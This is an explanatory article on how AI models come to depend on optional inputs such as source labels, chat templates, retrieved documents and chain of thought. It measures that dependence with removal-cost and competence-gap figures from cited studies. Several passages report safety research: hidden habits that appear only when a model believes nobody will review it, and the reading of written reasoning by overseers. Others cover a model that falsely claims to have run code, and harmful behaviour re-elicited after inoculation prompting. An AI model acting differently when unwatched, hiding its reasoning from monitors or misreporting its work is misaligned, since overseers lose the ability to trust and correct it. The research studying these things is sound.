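# How AI models come to depend on optional inputs, and how to detect and limit it

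## What an optional input is, and when dependence on it is hidden

An optional input is something the designers of an AI model supply to help it, though the model is supposed to work without it. It might be a document from a search engine, a page of standing instructions, or a label that gives the source of a training text. Models can come to depend on these inputs. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on web pages that always carried the address of their website, and another on pages without addresses. When both were tested without addresses, the first model averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, below the second model's 55.7.

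A loss like that can go unnoticed for a long time because it does not show while the help is available. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how a language model learns and what it reads.

### How a language model learns and what it reads

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, compare the main stage of training to a guessing game. The model predicts the next word of a real document, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that the correct word becomes more probable. The program scores each guess with a quantity called the loss:

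loss = −log p(correct next token, given all the tokens before it)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the average loss. For every weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, adjusts the weight slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next batch of text.

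The loss has no term for how the model reached its prediction. If a source label at the top of a page makes the next word easier to predict, gradient descent will strengthen the weights that use the label, even though the label may be missing when the model is used later.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network, but not the weights. An answer can therefore draw only on information in the weights and the context. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without being given a document.

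Much of the context in a finished product is text that the user never typed. The developer or operator usually puts a system prompt at the front, with standing instructions about the task, role and tone. The system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's model, runs to thousands of tokens. The chat template wraps the instructions and messages in fixed marker text that separates system, user and assistant turns. The network receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, so only these markers show where one speaker stops and another starts. Developers choose different markers, even for models built on the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a popular software library, shows two such chat models that mark the user's turn in quite different ways. The template is a borderline case of an optional input, because the people who train a chat model don't intend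 it to run without one, but it can look like mere formatting to anyone else.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents, such as a company's files or this morning's news, and adds the best matches to the context along with the question. Developers use RAG because parametric knowledge goes out of date and does not cover private files, and because a model relying on that knowledge sometimes writes fluent but false statements.

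The last of these inputs, the chain of thought (CoT), is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first got models to write it by putting worked examples in the prompt, and current models learn in training to produce it by default. This output becomes an input because a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token joins the context before the network computes the next. When the model starts its answer, its reasoning is already in the context, just as a retrieved document would be. An experimenter can cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. The results of outside programs that a model calls, such as a calculator or a web search, also join the context as text.

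### Removal cost, competence gap and influence

Dependence on an input can mean several things, and it helps to measure them separately. The basic tool is ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system and measuring what changes. For a model that had the optional input during training, A(with) is the score when the input is present and A(without) is the score when it is absent. B(without) is the score of a never-given baseline, a comparable model trained without the input from the start.

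removal cost = A(with) − A(without)

competence gap = B(without) − A(without)

influence = test cases in which the output changes after the input is gone or different ÷ all test cases

Suppose a firm trains a model to answer customers' questions with the relevant page of the product manual in its context. The model answers 80% of questions correctly with the page and 55% without it. A never-given baseline, trained without the manual pages, answers 65% correctly without the page. The removal cost is 25 points (80 minus 55), and the competence gap is 10 points (65 minus 55).

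The removal cost on its own cannot settle whether anything has gone wrong. Some questions have answers that appear only in the manual, and no amount of better training would let a model answer them without it. The competence gap deals with this by asking how well a comparable model manages under the same deprivation. If that model does better, the information was not the whole story, and the first model has lost a skill or never learned it. (The gap does not show which. For that, someone would have to test earlier versions of the same model.) Three invented cases with the same removal cost show how far the two measures can come apart:

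| Case | A(with) | A(without) | B(without) | Removal cost | Competence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input carries facts found nowhere else | 80 | 55 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Product-manual model | 80 | 55 | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| Redundant input | 80 | 55 | 80 | 25 | 25 |

The definitions also give a small identity:

removal cost = [A(with) − B(without)] + competence gap

The term in brackets is the advantage of having the input over never having had it. For the product-manual model, this advantage is 15 points, which together with the gap of 10 gives the 25-point drop in accuracy when the input is removed. A large drop is harmless when the bracketed term accounts for nearly all of it. When that term is zero, as with the redundant input, the model gained no accuracy from the input and now fails without it.

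The competence gap is more informative than the removal cost, but measuring it takes much more compute because it requires a second model rather than just a second run of a test. The main training run in the website-address experiment took Gao and colleagues 1,536 GPU hours, for a model with only 1.6 billion weights. A never-given baseline seldom exists for the largest commercial models, at least in public, so claims about them mostly have to rest on removal cost or influence. The website-address experiment yields a competence gap of 5.4 points, but its removal cost is unknown because the paper gives no score for the always-labelled model with its addresses back in place. A competence gap can also be negative. In the same study, a model whose addresses were removed for the last tenth of training finished 1 point ahead of the baseline.

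If the baseline is smaller or was trained for less time, the gap reflects those differences as well as the effect of the input.

Influence counts changed answers even when the score stays the same. If removing the manual page in a test of 100 questions makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the removal cost is zero but the influence is at least 20%. Similarly, a system prompt that only asks for a formal tone might change every reply without making any of them better or worse. A removal cost of 25 points, however, implies an influence of at least 25%, because an answer has to change to go from right to wrong.

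Measuring influence still requires a control, because models usually choose each token partly at random and two runs on an identical context can differ. The experimenter has to either make the model pick the most probable token every time or count how often answers differ between runs with the same input.

### Why nobody notices

If developers include the manual page in every test of the model that scores 80% with it, the score will be 80% whether the competence gap is zero or 25 points. This is an easy habit to fall into, since a sensible test copies the conditions of normal use. If no document lists the page as a requirement either, which is likely enough when everyone calls it optional, the first evidence of the dependence will come when the page goes missing or someone rewrites it.

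Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem before chatbots were common, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), drawing on experience with live prediction systems. Technical debt is software engineers' term for the extra work that building something quickly creates later, and they argued that in machine learning it is unusually hard to see. Compilers and linkers can identify the code that a program depends on, but few tools did the same for data, so a model could use a signal from another team's system without anyone keeping track of the connection. The other team might then change the signal without knowing who used it. Even correcting an error in the signal could do harm if the model had adapted to that error.

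Optional inputs come closest to what Sculley and colleagues call underutilized data dependencies, which are input signals that a model uses even though they add little to its performance. In their hypothetical example, a system is changing from old product numbers to new ones, and the engineers keep both as inputs to ease the transition. New products get only a new number, old products may have both, and the model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on those products. This is the redundant input in the table.

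Such inputs enter models in ordinary ways. An early feature becomes redundant when better ones are added, and no one checks whether it is still needed. A team with a deadline tests several features together, finds that they help as a group, and adds them all. Sometimes an engineer keeps a feature for a tiny gain. In other cases, two features are correlated in the training data and the model relies on the one that is not the cause, which works until the correlation breaks.

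The paper recommends regular leave-one-feature-out tests, which drop each input in turn and measure the result. It does not specify whether to retrain the model after each drop, and the choice matters a good deal. Dropping the old product numbers from the finished model gives the removal cost, which is large. Retraining without them gives a never-given baseline, which performs as well as the original and so shows that the numbers were unnecessary. Someone who ran only the first test might conclude that the old numbers were vital and keep them indefinitely.

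The paper reports no experiment and its product-number story is hypothetical, so its claims rest on practitioners' experience. Its method also suits systems with a fixed list of features. A language model's context is instead free text that varies between requests, and deciding what counts as one input takes judgement.

Language models also make the problem worse because they rarely fail visibly. A program tends to stop with an error message when a file is missing, but a language model still returns fluent text when a document is missing or the markers around the user's message are wrong. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), a blog post about these markers, warned that using a format different from the one in training usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation".

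Leaving the input out of a test does not always expose the dependence, either. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on artificial languages, some of them with labels that identified the grammar behind each sentence. When tested without labels, the models did not differ significantly in average next-token loss, the usual measure. But when given only the first five tokens of a sentence to continue, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical result 81% of the time, while the model trained with the fullest labels never did, even though half of its training text had no labels. Most positions in a text come after plenty of other text, so an average over all of them can easily hide a failure at the start.

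### When dependence is a fault and when it is wanted

Whether relying on an input is a fault depends on what the designers promised and what is likely to happen to that input. The product-manual model's ten-point gap is a fault if the page will sometimes be absent, because customers will then get worse answers than a plainer model would have given them. If the firm can guarantee the page, the gap may matter very little, but the page is then a requirement and should be documented as one.

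People often supply an optional input because they want the model to depend on it. A hospital that puts a patient's record into the context wants the answer to change when the record does, and it would be alarming if the record had little influence. An operator who writes a system prompt presumably wants it to have an effect. The dependence becomes a problem when the record is wrong or someone has tampered with the system prompt, because a model that follows its inputs faithfully will follow those too.

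Some overseers want models to depend on written reasoning as much as possible. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, hope to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, which is most promising when a model cannot do the task without writing. Their argument is based on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. While a transformer computes a token, information moves only forward through a fixed number of layers. Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through a token the model has written, so any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the text at some point.

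Korbak and colleagues separate tasks on which a model needs to reason in writing from tasks on which it merely tends to. The tendency could fade with further training, while the need shows up as a large drop in performance when the written reasoning is removed. Even when the drop is large, the model may not write down all of the relevant reasoning. A model that learned to do the same hard task without writing anything down would be an improvement for most users, because it would be faster and cheaper, but an overseer who had relied on the text would lose that source of information.

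## How training creates the dependence

Gradient descent changes a weight only when the change would reduce the remaining error. If an optional input already accounts for most of what a model has to predict, little error remains, and the weights that could make the same predictions from the main input get only small updates. As a result, even a model with just two weights can end up worse at using its main input than if it had been trained without the optional one.

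### An easy cue and a harder one

Suppose a model has to estimate a hidden signal s, which averages zero and has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). It receives two noisy readings. The main input x is s plus noise of variance 1, and the optional input z is s plus separate noise of variance 0.25, which makes z the better reading. The model's estimate is a·x + b·z, and training adjusts the weights a and b to lower the average squared error. Apart from a constant factor, gradient descent pushes the two weights by these amounts:

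push on a = 1 − 2a − b

push on b = 1 − a − 1.25b

Because b appears in the first line, the push on a shrinks as the weight on z grows, even though x is as informative as before. Without z, the weight on x would rise to a = 1/2, where 1 − 2a is zero. With z available, both pushes reach zero at a = 1/6 and b = 4/6.

Those weights are right as long as z is present. Each reading counts in proportion to 1 divided by its noise variance, which gives 1 for x and 4 for z, and the knowledge that s tends to lie near zero counts for 1 more. Dividing by the total of 6 gives a weight of 1/6 for x and 4/6 for z. If the model then receives a zero in place of z, its estimate is only x/6, and its squared error is (5/6)² + (1/6)². The first term comes from shrinking the signal too much, and the second from the noise in x.

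| Model and test | Weight on x | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with z, tested with z | 1/6 | 6/36 = 0.167 |
| Trained with z, tested with z set to zero | 1/6 | 26/36 = 0.722 |
| Trained on x alone | 1/2 | 18/36 = 0.5 |

Lower is better here, so the order of subtraction is the reverse of that for test scores. The removal cost is 20/36, or 0.556, and the competence gap is 8/36, or 0.222. The remaining 0.333 of the removal cost comes from losing the information in a good reading.

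If both weights start at zero and training takes small steps, the weight on x climbs to about 0.29, then falls back to 0.167 as the weight on z keeps rising. The error without z increases from about 0.59 at that peak to 0.72 at the end of training. As the weight on x falls, the model gets better with z and worse without it, but the training loss shows only the improvement.

A model with one fixed weight on x can't adapt when z goes missing. A neural network could in principle learn one way of working for when the cue is present and another for when it is absent, but gradient descent has no reason to build the second unless some training examples lack the cue. (Input dropout supplies such examples.)

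The logarithmic loss of a language model also weakens the push. The network gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability it already has. If the text alone gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.5. If a source label raises the probability to 0.9, the push drops to 0.1, and anything in the text that could have supported the same prediction gets a fifth of the training signal. Full web addresses can work this way. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that training loss fell visibly faster when documents carried them. They attribute this to copying, because the end of an address often summarises the page that follows.

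Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for image and toy classifiers. It analyzes a class in which every example has one distinctive feature and only some examples have a second. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the common one slows the learning of the rarer one. In an experiment with photographs, all the dog photos were brightened and all the cat photos darkened, so the network could tell the two classes apart by brightness alone.

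A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), shows that a small change in the data can cause this. A small network learned to separate two groups of points on a plane using both their horizontal and vertical positions. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network learned to use the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Its loss was already negligible, so there was almost no gradient left to train it to use the vertical position.

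### Source labels in a real language model

Labels on training text allow a test at a more realistic scale, and developers use them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model of that name, describes starting each training text with its content type, language, domain and source.

The clearest controlled experiment is still the website-address study by Gao and colleagues. Each 1.6-billion-weight model was trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text, and the models differed only in when during training the documents included their addresses. A document with an address began with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covered only the document text, so the models were trained to predict the text that followed the address, but not the address. Every test question came with five worked examples and no address. The last column below averages the eight tasks without their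 own column.

| Training text | Ten-task average | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | Other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addresses (standard training) | 55.7 | 64.8 | 42.7 | 56.2 |
| Addresses on every document | 50.3 | 37.2 | 28.8 | 54.6 |
| 90% with addresses, 10% without, mixed throughout | 56.4 | 63.7 | 43.1 | 57.2 |
| Addresses for the first 90% of training, then none (cooldown) | 56.7 | 63.8 | 44.1 | 57.4 |

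About three-quarters of the 5.4-point competence gap comes from two of the ten tests: CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the always-labelled model scored 5.8 points higher than the standard one. A general failure to learn from text would presumably have lowered all ten scores. Gao and colleagues do not explain the pattern, so it would be risky to treat the average as a measure of lost general ability.

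Sixteen billion unlabelled tokens were enough to prevent the drop, whether they came throughout training or at the end. After the cooldown, the model still responded to addresses. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples, it scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. But across all ten tasks, adding an invented but suitable address raised the average only from 56.7 to 57.2.

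Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a random string such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, always using the same string for the same site. With a cooldown, the average was again 56.7. A label therefore does not need to mean anything to be useful, as long as it shows which documents belong together. It seems to need enough detail, though, because a model trained with only the ending of each address, such as "org", averaged 56.2. All of these variants included a cooldown, so the results help explain why labels are useful but do not show whether random strings on every document would have caused the same drop as real addresses.

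Each row of the table comes from a single training run. To estimate the effect of chance, Gao and colleagues took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times, each time on different text. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. A gap of 5.4 points is far larger than the differences between these runs. But the three runs shared nine-tenths of their training, so they probably understate how much fully separate runs would vary. This makes the 0.3-point difference between the mixture and the cooldown hard to interpret.

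Evidence for the 1-point gain over standard training is mixed. Gao and colleagues saw gains of 0.2 to 1.1 points with other model sizes and text collections, but Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the benefit of labels followed by a cooldown. Their model averaged 46.7, the same as with standard training, although they used different text and a different test suite. Their model did improve with a 90/10 mixture, to 47.8, and in *Beyond URLs* Fan and colleagues measured an average of 47.7 over three runs with the mixture. Neither study trained a model with addresses on every document throughout training, so the drop to 50.3 has still been measured in only one run.

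### Why short prompts suffer most

The artificial-language study by Higuchi and colleagues suggests what a model fails to learn when labels are available. Each training sentence came from one of 32 grammars, which differed in which of two sets of rules they used at each of five levels. The labels revealed the choice at one, three or all five levels. Like the topic or type of a real document, the grammar affects the whole text but isn't stated in it.

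A model that has to continue a sentence without a label faces two tasks, and the probability of a continuation splits accordingly:

p(continuation | prompt) = sum over all grammars of p(continuation | prompt, grammar) × p(grammar | prompt)

Without a label, the model has to infer the grammar from the prompt and then continue in that grammar. When a training sentence carries a full label, the grammar is already given, so the model practises only continuing. Higuchi and colleagues argue that labels therefore make continuing easier to learn but leave the model poor at inferring the grammar. This hardly matters after a long prompt, which makes the grammar clear, but after a short one the model has to infer the grammar from a few clues.

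To check this, they trained simple classifiers to read the grammar from the network's internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models whose labels had covered three or five levels, but clearly better on the model trained without labels. Most of the difference had gone after 50 to 100 tokens. The share of grammatical continuations followed a similar course:

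| Levels that the labels revealed | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Labels for some of the levels improved results on longer prompts, while the fullest labels never clearly beat having none. A similar but weaker pattern appears in real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues tested their 90/10 model without addresses and found a gain of 1.1 points with five worked examples in the prompt, but only 0.2 with none.

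The account doesn't fully explain the results. Even the models with the fullest labels could practise inferring the grammar on the unlabelled half of their training sentences, and it isn't obvious why halving the practice should ruin their accuracy. It is also unclear why the lost accuracy doesn't show up in the next-token loss. Higuchi and colleagues measured the loss at separate positions as well as on average, and at position five it was 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with the fullest ones. Sentences in these languages run from 32 to 243 tokens, and a single wrong token makes a sentence ungrammatical, so errors too small to register in the loss could add up. That is a guess, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

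A likely cause of the drop in the website-address experiment is that the always-labelled model had never seen a document without an address line, so every test prompt was unfamiliar from the first token. Short prompts can't explain the drop, because the model did badly even with five worked examples before every question, which should be enough text to reveal the kind of document.

### A missing skill or a hidden one

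A competence gap can arise because the model never learned to do the task from its main input, or because it learned the skill but uses it only when the cue is present. The difference hardly matters for measuring current performance, but it matters a great deal for repair, because a model that lacks the skill has to be taught it, while one that already has it only needs to be made to use it without the cue.

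The linear model lacks a skill. Its weight on x is 1/6, and no value of z will change that to 1/2. Higuchi and colleagues' models seem to have lacked a skill too, because classifiers could not identify the grammar after five tokens, though a simple classifier can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Some designers deliberately keep knowledge out of the weights by having the model store facts elsewhere and look them up.

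Hidden skills are easiest to see in fine-tuning, the further training developers give a model after its main training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. But when the researchers began every training example with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and then removed that prompt for testing, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

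Their explanation closely resembles the linear example. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so the Spanish answers produce little error and do little to teach the model to speak Spanish in general. Nothing in the prompt makes capitals more likely, so the model learns to use them in general. In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that a similar-looking prompt that did not mention the unwanted behaviour failed to contain it. They also tested a prompt that relied on an invented association, such as a character named Alice who writes in capitals, and it worked only after they had taught the model that association.

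A habit that disappears when the prompt is removed may still be in the weights. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful advice, such as bad medical or financial tips, under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Only 1.2% of the answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile with no system prompt, but 48.1% were with the training prompt. Some of that increase may be obedience, since the prompt asks for malice and a model without the harmful training might also comply to some extent. Obedience can't explain another case they describe, from Tan and colleagues, in which the prompt "You write secure code" brought back malicious behaviour that training had tied to the evil-assistant prompt.

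Tan and colleagues wanted the model to show the habit only when the prompt was present. A developer who trains a useful skill under a fixed prompt could create the same dependence by accident, and the skill would then be weaker whenever the prompt was missing.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to use a cue with the usual form but no useful content, such as the address of a made-up quiz site. The address contains no answers, so if it restored the scores of a model trained with addresses on every document, the ability must already have been in the weights. Gao and colleagues tried invented addresses on the standard model and the cooldown model, but they report no such test for the always-labelled model.

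### What quick recovery can show

Briefly retraining a model without the cue is an unreliable test of whether it already had the skill, because some skills are easy to learn. The linear model recovers quickly even though it lacked the skill. When it trains again without z, its weight on x moves from 1/6 towards 1/2. A model starting from zero needs only about a fifth more steps to come within 0.05 of the same value.

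Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, treat the difference between bringing out a skill and teaching one as a question of how much information training adds. They note that a hidden skill and an absent one can produce identical scores before any retraining. Their measure compares how well the model predicted each training example before learning from it with how well the finished model predicts new ones:

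excess description length = sum over training examples of (loss before learning from the example − final test loss)

A small total means that training had little to add, as expected of a hidden skill. But two of their toy models show that a fast early gain can be misleading. A single example can teach a model a lot, just as one solved line of a letter-shift cipher would reveal the shift for every later message. A model can also improve sharply at the start just by learning the format of the answers. Similarly, a model trained only on labelled documents might regain many points just by getting used to text without a header.

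Recovery speed is more informative when there is a control model and the retraining is limited. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models with bad habits, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the system prompt suggested nobody would review the answers. Each had a matching control without the habit, and none of the ten prompting attacks they tried could distinguish a model from its control. They then fine-tuned all ten models on examples that showed the habits openly, updating only a random fraction of the weights. When they updated 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden habit learned to show it openly faster than its control in all five pairs. Neither model learned anything when too few weights were updated, and the difference disappeared when too many were.

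The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Fine-tuning 5% of the trainable weights brought this behaviour to 64% of the level that full fine-tuning reached. Two bad habits that an earlier search had not found in the model stayed at zero. These experiments tested behaviours the models were already capable of, so using the method to detect a missing skill would be an extrapolation.

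The website-address experiment allows a rough comparison of this kind, because Gao and colleagues also tested the standard model early in its training. After 16 billion tokens, the same number as in the cooldown, the standard model averaged 48.7. The model trained on 144 billion tokens with addresses, followed by the cooldown without them, averaged 56.7, so it must have learned much of what it could do without addresses before they were removed.

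The evidence differs between the two tasks with the largest drops. On CommonsenseQA, the standard model reached 56.0 after those first 16 billion tokens, far above the 37.2 of the always-labelled model after ten times as much text. A cooldown is evidently long enough to teach most of that task from scratch, so the recovery to 63.8 is weak evidence on whether the skill was missing or hidden. On ARC-Challenge, the standard model had reached only 34.2 by that point and needed more than 90 billion tokens to pass 42, while the model with the cooldown scored 44.1. This suggests that the skill was present but tied to the address, but it isn't conclusive, because a network that has already read 144 billion tokens probably learns new material faster than an untrained one. A fairer control would be a model that had read just as much text without any chance to pick up the skill, which would be hard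 to build.

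## Retrieved documents

A source label can only hint at what a text will contain, but a retrieved document may hold the answer itself. A model with the document in its context can copy the answer from the text or recall it from its weights, and if the two agree, the output is the same either way. Removing the document then shows only whether the model could have managed without it. To find out where an answer came from, experimenters usually edit the document so that it supports a different answer, and see which one the model gives. (Causal mediation, which intervenes on the activity inside the network, is another way to separate the two.)

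Researchers call a test without documents closed-book and a test with them open-book. Studies of misleading documents often begin with a closed-book test and keep only the questions the model gets right, because a wrong answer after a misleading document is little evidence that the document caused the error if the model would have been wrong without it.

An instruction can make a model rely entirely on the documents it is given. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports on a model told to answer only from its context. It answered 83.7% of questions correctly without documents and about six percentage points fewer with retrieved documents. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it replied "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. When the context held three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The removal cost here is negative,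 since the model did better without the documents. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the test without documents needed different wording, as a model can't be told to answer only from a context it doesn't have.

### What training with retrieval does to memory

Developers usually add retrieval to a finished model. Some researchers have instead trained models with it from the start, hoping that the network could be smaller if a database stored the facts. The best-known example is RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in 2022. RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens and searches a database for passages similar to each chunk. Extra layers then use those passages, and the text that followed them, to help predict the next chunk. With a large enough database, RETRO had 4% as many weights as GPT-3 and performed about as well on a standard collection of text.

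Much of that gain seems to have come from copying the retrieved text. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt a small RETRO and ran it with the retrieval layers on and off. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, 42% on code and 3% on Wikipedia. They sorted tokens by the length of the matching run of text in the retrieved passages. The loss on tokens with a five-token match was 6% of the loss on tokens with no match. Retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance for tokens with no match.

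Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) reached the same view in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* by changing RETRO's search method. RETRO normally looks for passages with a similar meaning, but at test time they used BM25, an older method that matches words. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with the search by meaning and 8.95 with BM25.

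Neither group trained a baseline model without retrieval. Their switched-off model had learned with retrieval, so these differences measure the effect of removing it. Both papers note that in the original RETRO results, the switched-off model scored almost the same as a model trained without retrieval, which suggests a competence gap near zero. But that comparison used average next-token loss, and most tokens in a text aren't facts, so the average could hide a loss of factual memory. In the artificial-grammar experiments, a similar average hid a complete failure on short prompts.

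Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, trained the missing baseline and tested the models' knowledge of facts directly. Their models fill in gaps in a text instead of continuing it. To imitate a perfect search, a second network read a paraphrase of the complete passage and passed its contents to the model. The paraphrases kept the meaning but shared little wording with the original, so the model could not simply copy from them. The baseline models were the same size and trained on the same Wikipedia text, about 400 million words, but without paraphrases.

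Samuel and colleagues tested every model closed-book. The retrieval-trained models performed badly when cut off from the second network, because they had never run without its signal. The researchers therefore replaced that network with a linear layer and trained only that layer, so that each model could adapt to the missing signal without learning new facts. The scores below are for their largest models, which have 98 million weights.

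| Closed-book test | Trained without retrieval | Retrieval, half of the passages irrelevant | Retrieval, all passages relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from SQuAD | 32.1 | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| Facts from T-REx | 53.6 | 49.1 | 41.5 |
| Facts from ConceptNet | 20.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 46.0 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| Sentence structure (linear probe) | 78.1 | 79.8 | 80.2 |

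The competence gap on SQuAD facts is 16.3 points, about half the baseline's score. Because of the replacement layer, an unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the gap, so the models probably never stored the facts. They also got worse at using distant parts of a passage, which Samuel and colleagues attribute to training that rewarded looking at the paraphrase instead. Their understanding of sentence structure improved slightly. Making half the passages irrelevant, which works somewhat like withholding them at random, narrowed the SQuAD gap to 8.9 points.

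These results are compatible with RETRO's. A paraphrase of the whole passage helps a model predict nearly every missing word, while RETRO's passages helped only where the wording matched, so the model still had to learn the rest in its weights. However, the models in the 2024 study are tiny by current standards. The gap on SQuAD facts was larger at 28 and 98 million weights than at 9 million, and nobody can safely predict what it would be at a hundred billion.

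Some designers want a model to depend on retrieval. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built limited-memory models that look facts up in a database. A helper model first marked facts, such as a person's date of birth, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Before each fact, it inserted a database query and the value the database would return. The training loss excluded the returned values, so the model learned to write queries and use the replies but was not trained to predict the replies themselves. When the finished model writes a query, software fetches the value and adds it to the context.

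The never-given baseline is a standard model with the same design and training text but no queries. The results below are for the models with 382 million weights. FactScore is the share of facts in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes short factual statements.

| | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Limited-memory model, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
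| Limited-memory model, database on | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Removal cost | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| Competence gap | 1.2 | 13.5 |

Removing the database lowers performance by nearly the same amount on both tests, but on biographies almost all of the loss is information that the standard model never had. A model this small gets most biographical details wrong without help, so there was little knowledge to lose. On T-REx, over two-thirds of the loss is competence gap. Some of those 13.5 points may arise because the model was trained with replies to its queries and now receives none. In return for this dependence, the operator can make the model forget a fact by deleting a database entry, without retraining.

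Most deployed systems use models that learned without retrieval, and Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied that arrangement on a larger scale. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and added a search only at test time. Each model is its own never-given baseline, so the competence gap is zero by construction and any difference between open-book and closed-book results is the value of the documents. They fitted the loss on the correct answer with this formula:

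loss = closed-book loss − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the searchable collection. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, δ is about 0.6, so a model ten times larger, with the same amount of training text per weight, gains about a quarter as much from retrieval. On seven of the nine tests, the gain shrank with both model size and amount of training. In accuracy on multiple-choice tests, however, larger and better-trained models mostly gained more. A document can raise the probability a small model gives the right answer without making it the most probable choice.

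Singh and colleagues found that a collection with only one searchable token per model weight gave a median gain that was 91% of the largest they saw. Searching text the model had already seen also helped. For models with at least 728 million weights, searching text from their own training data gave 72–92% of the improvement that unseen text gave. A gain from retrieval therefore doesn't prove that the information was missing from training, because the model may have been trained on the document and still be unable to recall it well enough to answer.

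### When the document is wrong or off-topic

Studies of misleading documents usually measure one form of influence, the share of questions that a model answers correctly without documents but gets wrong with them. Yigit-Sert (2026) chose 100 questions about common misconceptions for *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly without documents. Yigit-Sert then supplied three passages per question, either Wikipedia extracts or false explanations that a language model had written in an encyclopedic tone.

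GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers with no false passages, 31 with one, 34 with two and 42 with three. Three false passages therefore accounted for a net increase of only 14 lost answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, lost 42% of its correct answers with clean passages and 56% with false ones.

The losses with clean passages look mostly like hedging. Yigit-Sert graded the confidence of each wrong answer from 0 to 2, and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with false passages than with clean ones. Because the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most about 0.4. The automatic search probably returned passages that didn't settle the question, and the model wavered or gave no definite answer, as in the Kaepernick example. The sample is small, and without a second closed-book run we can't tell how many of the 74 would have changed by chance.

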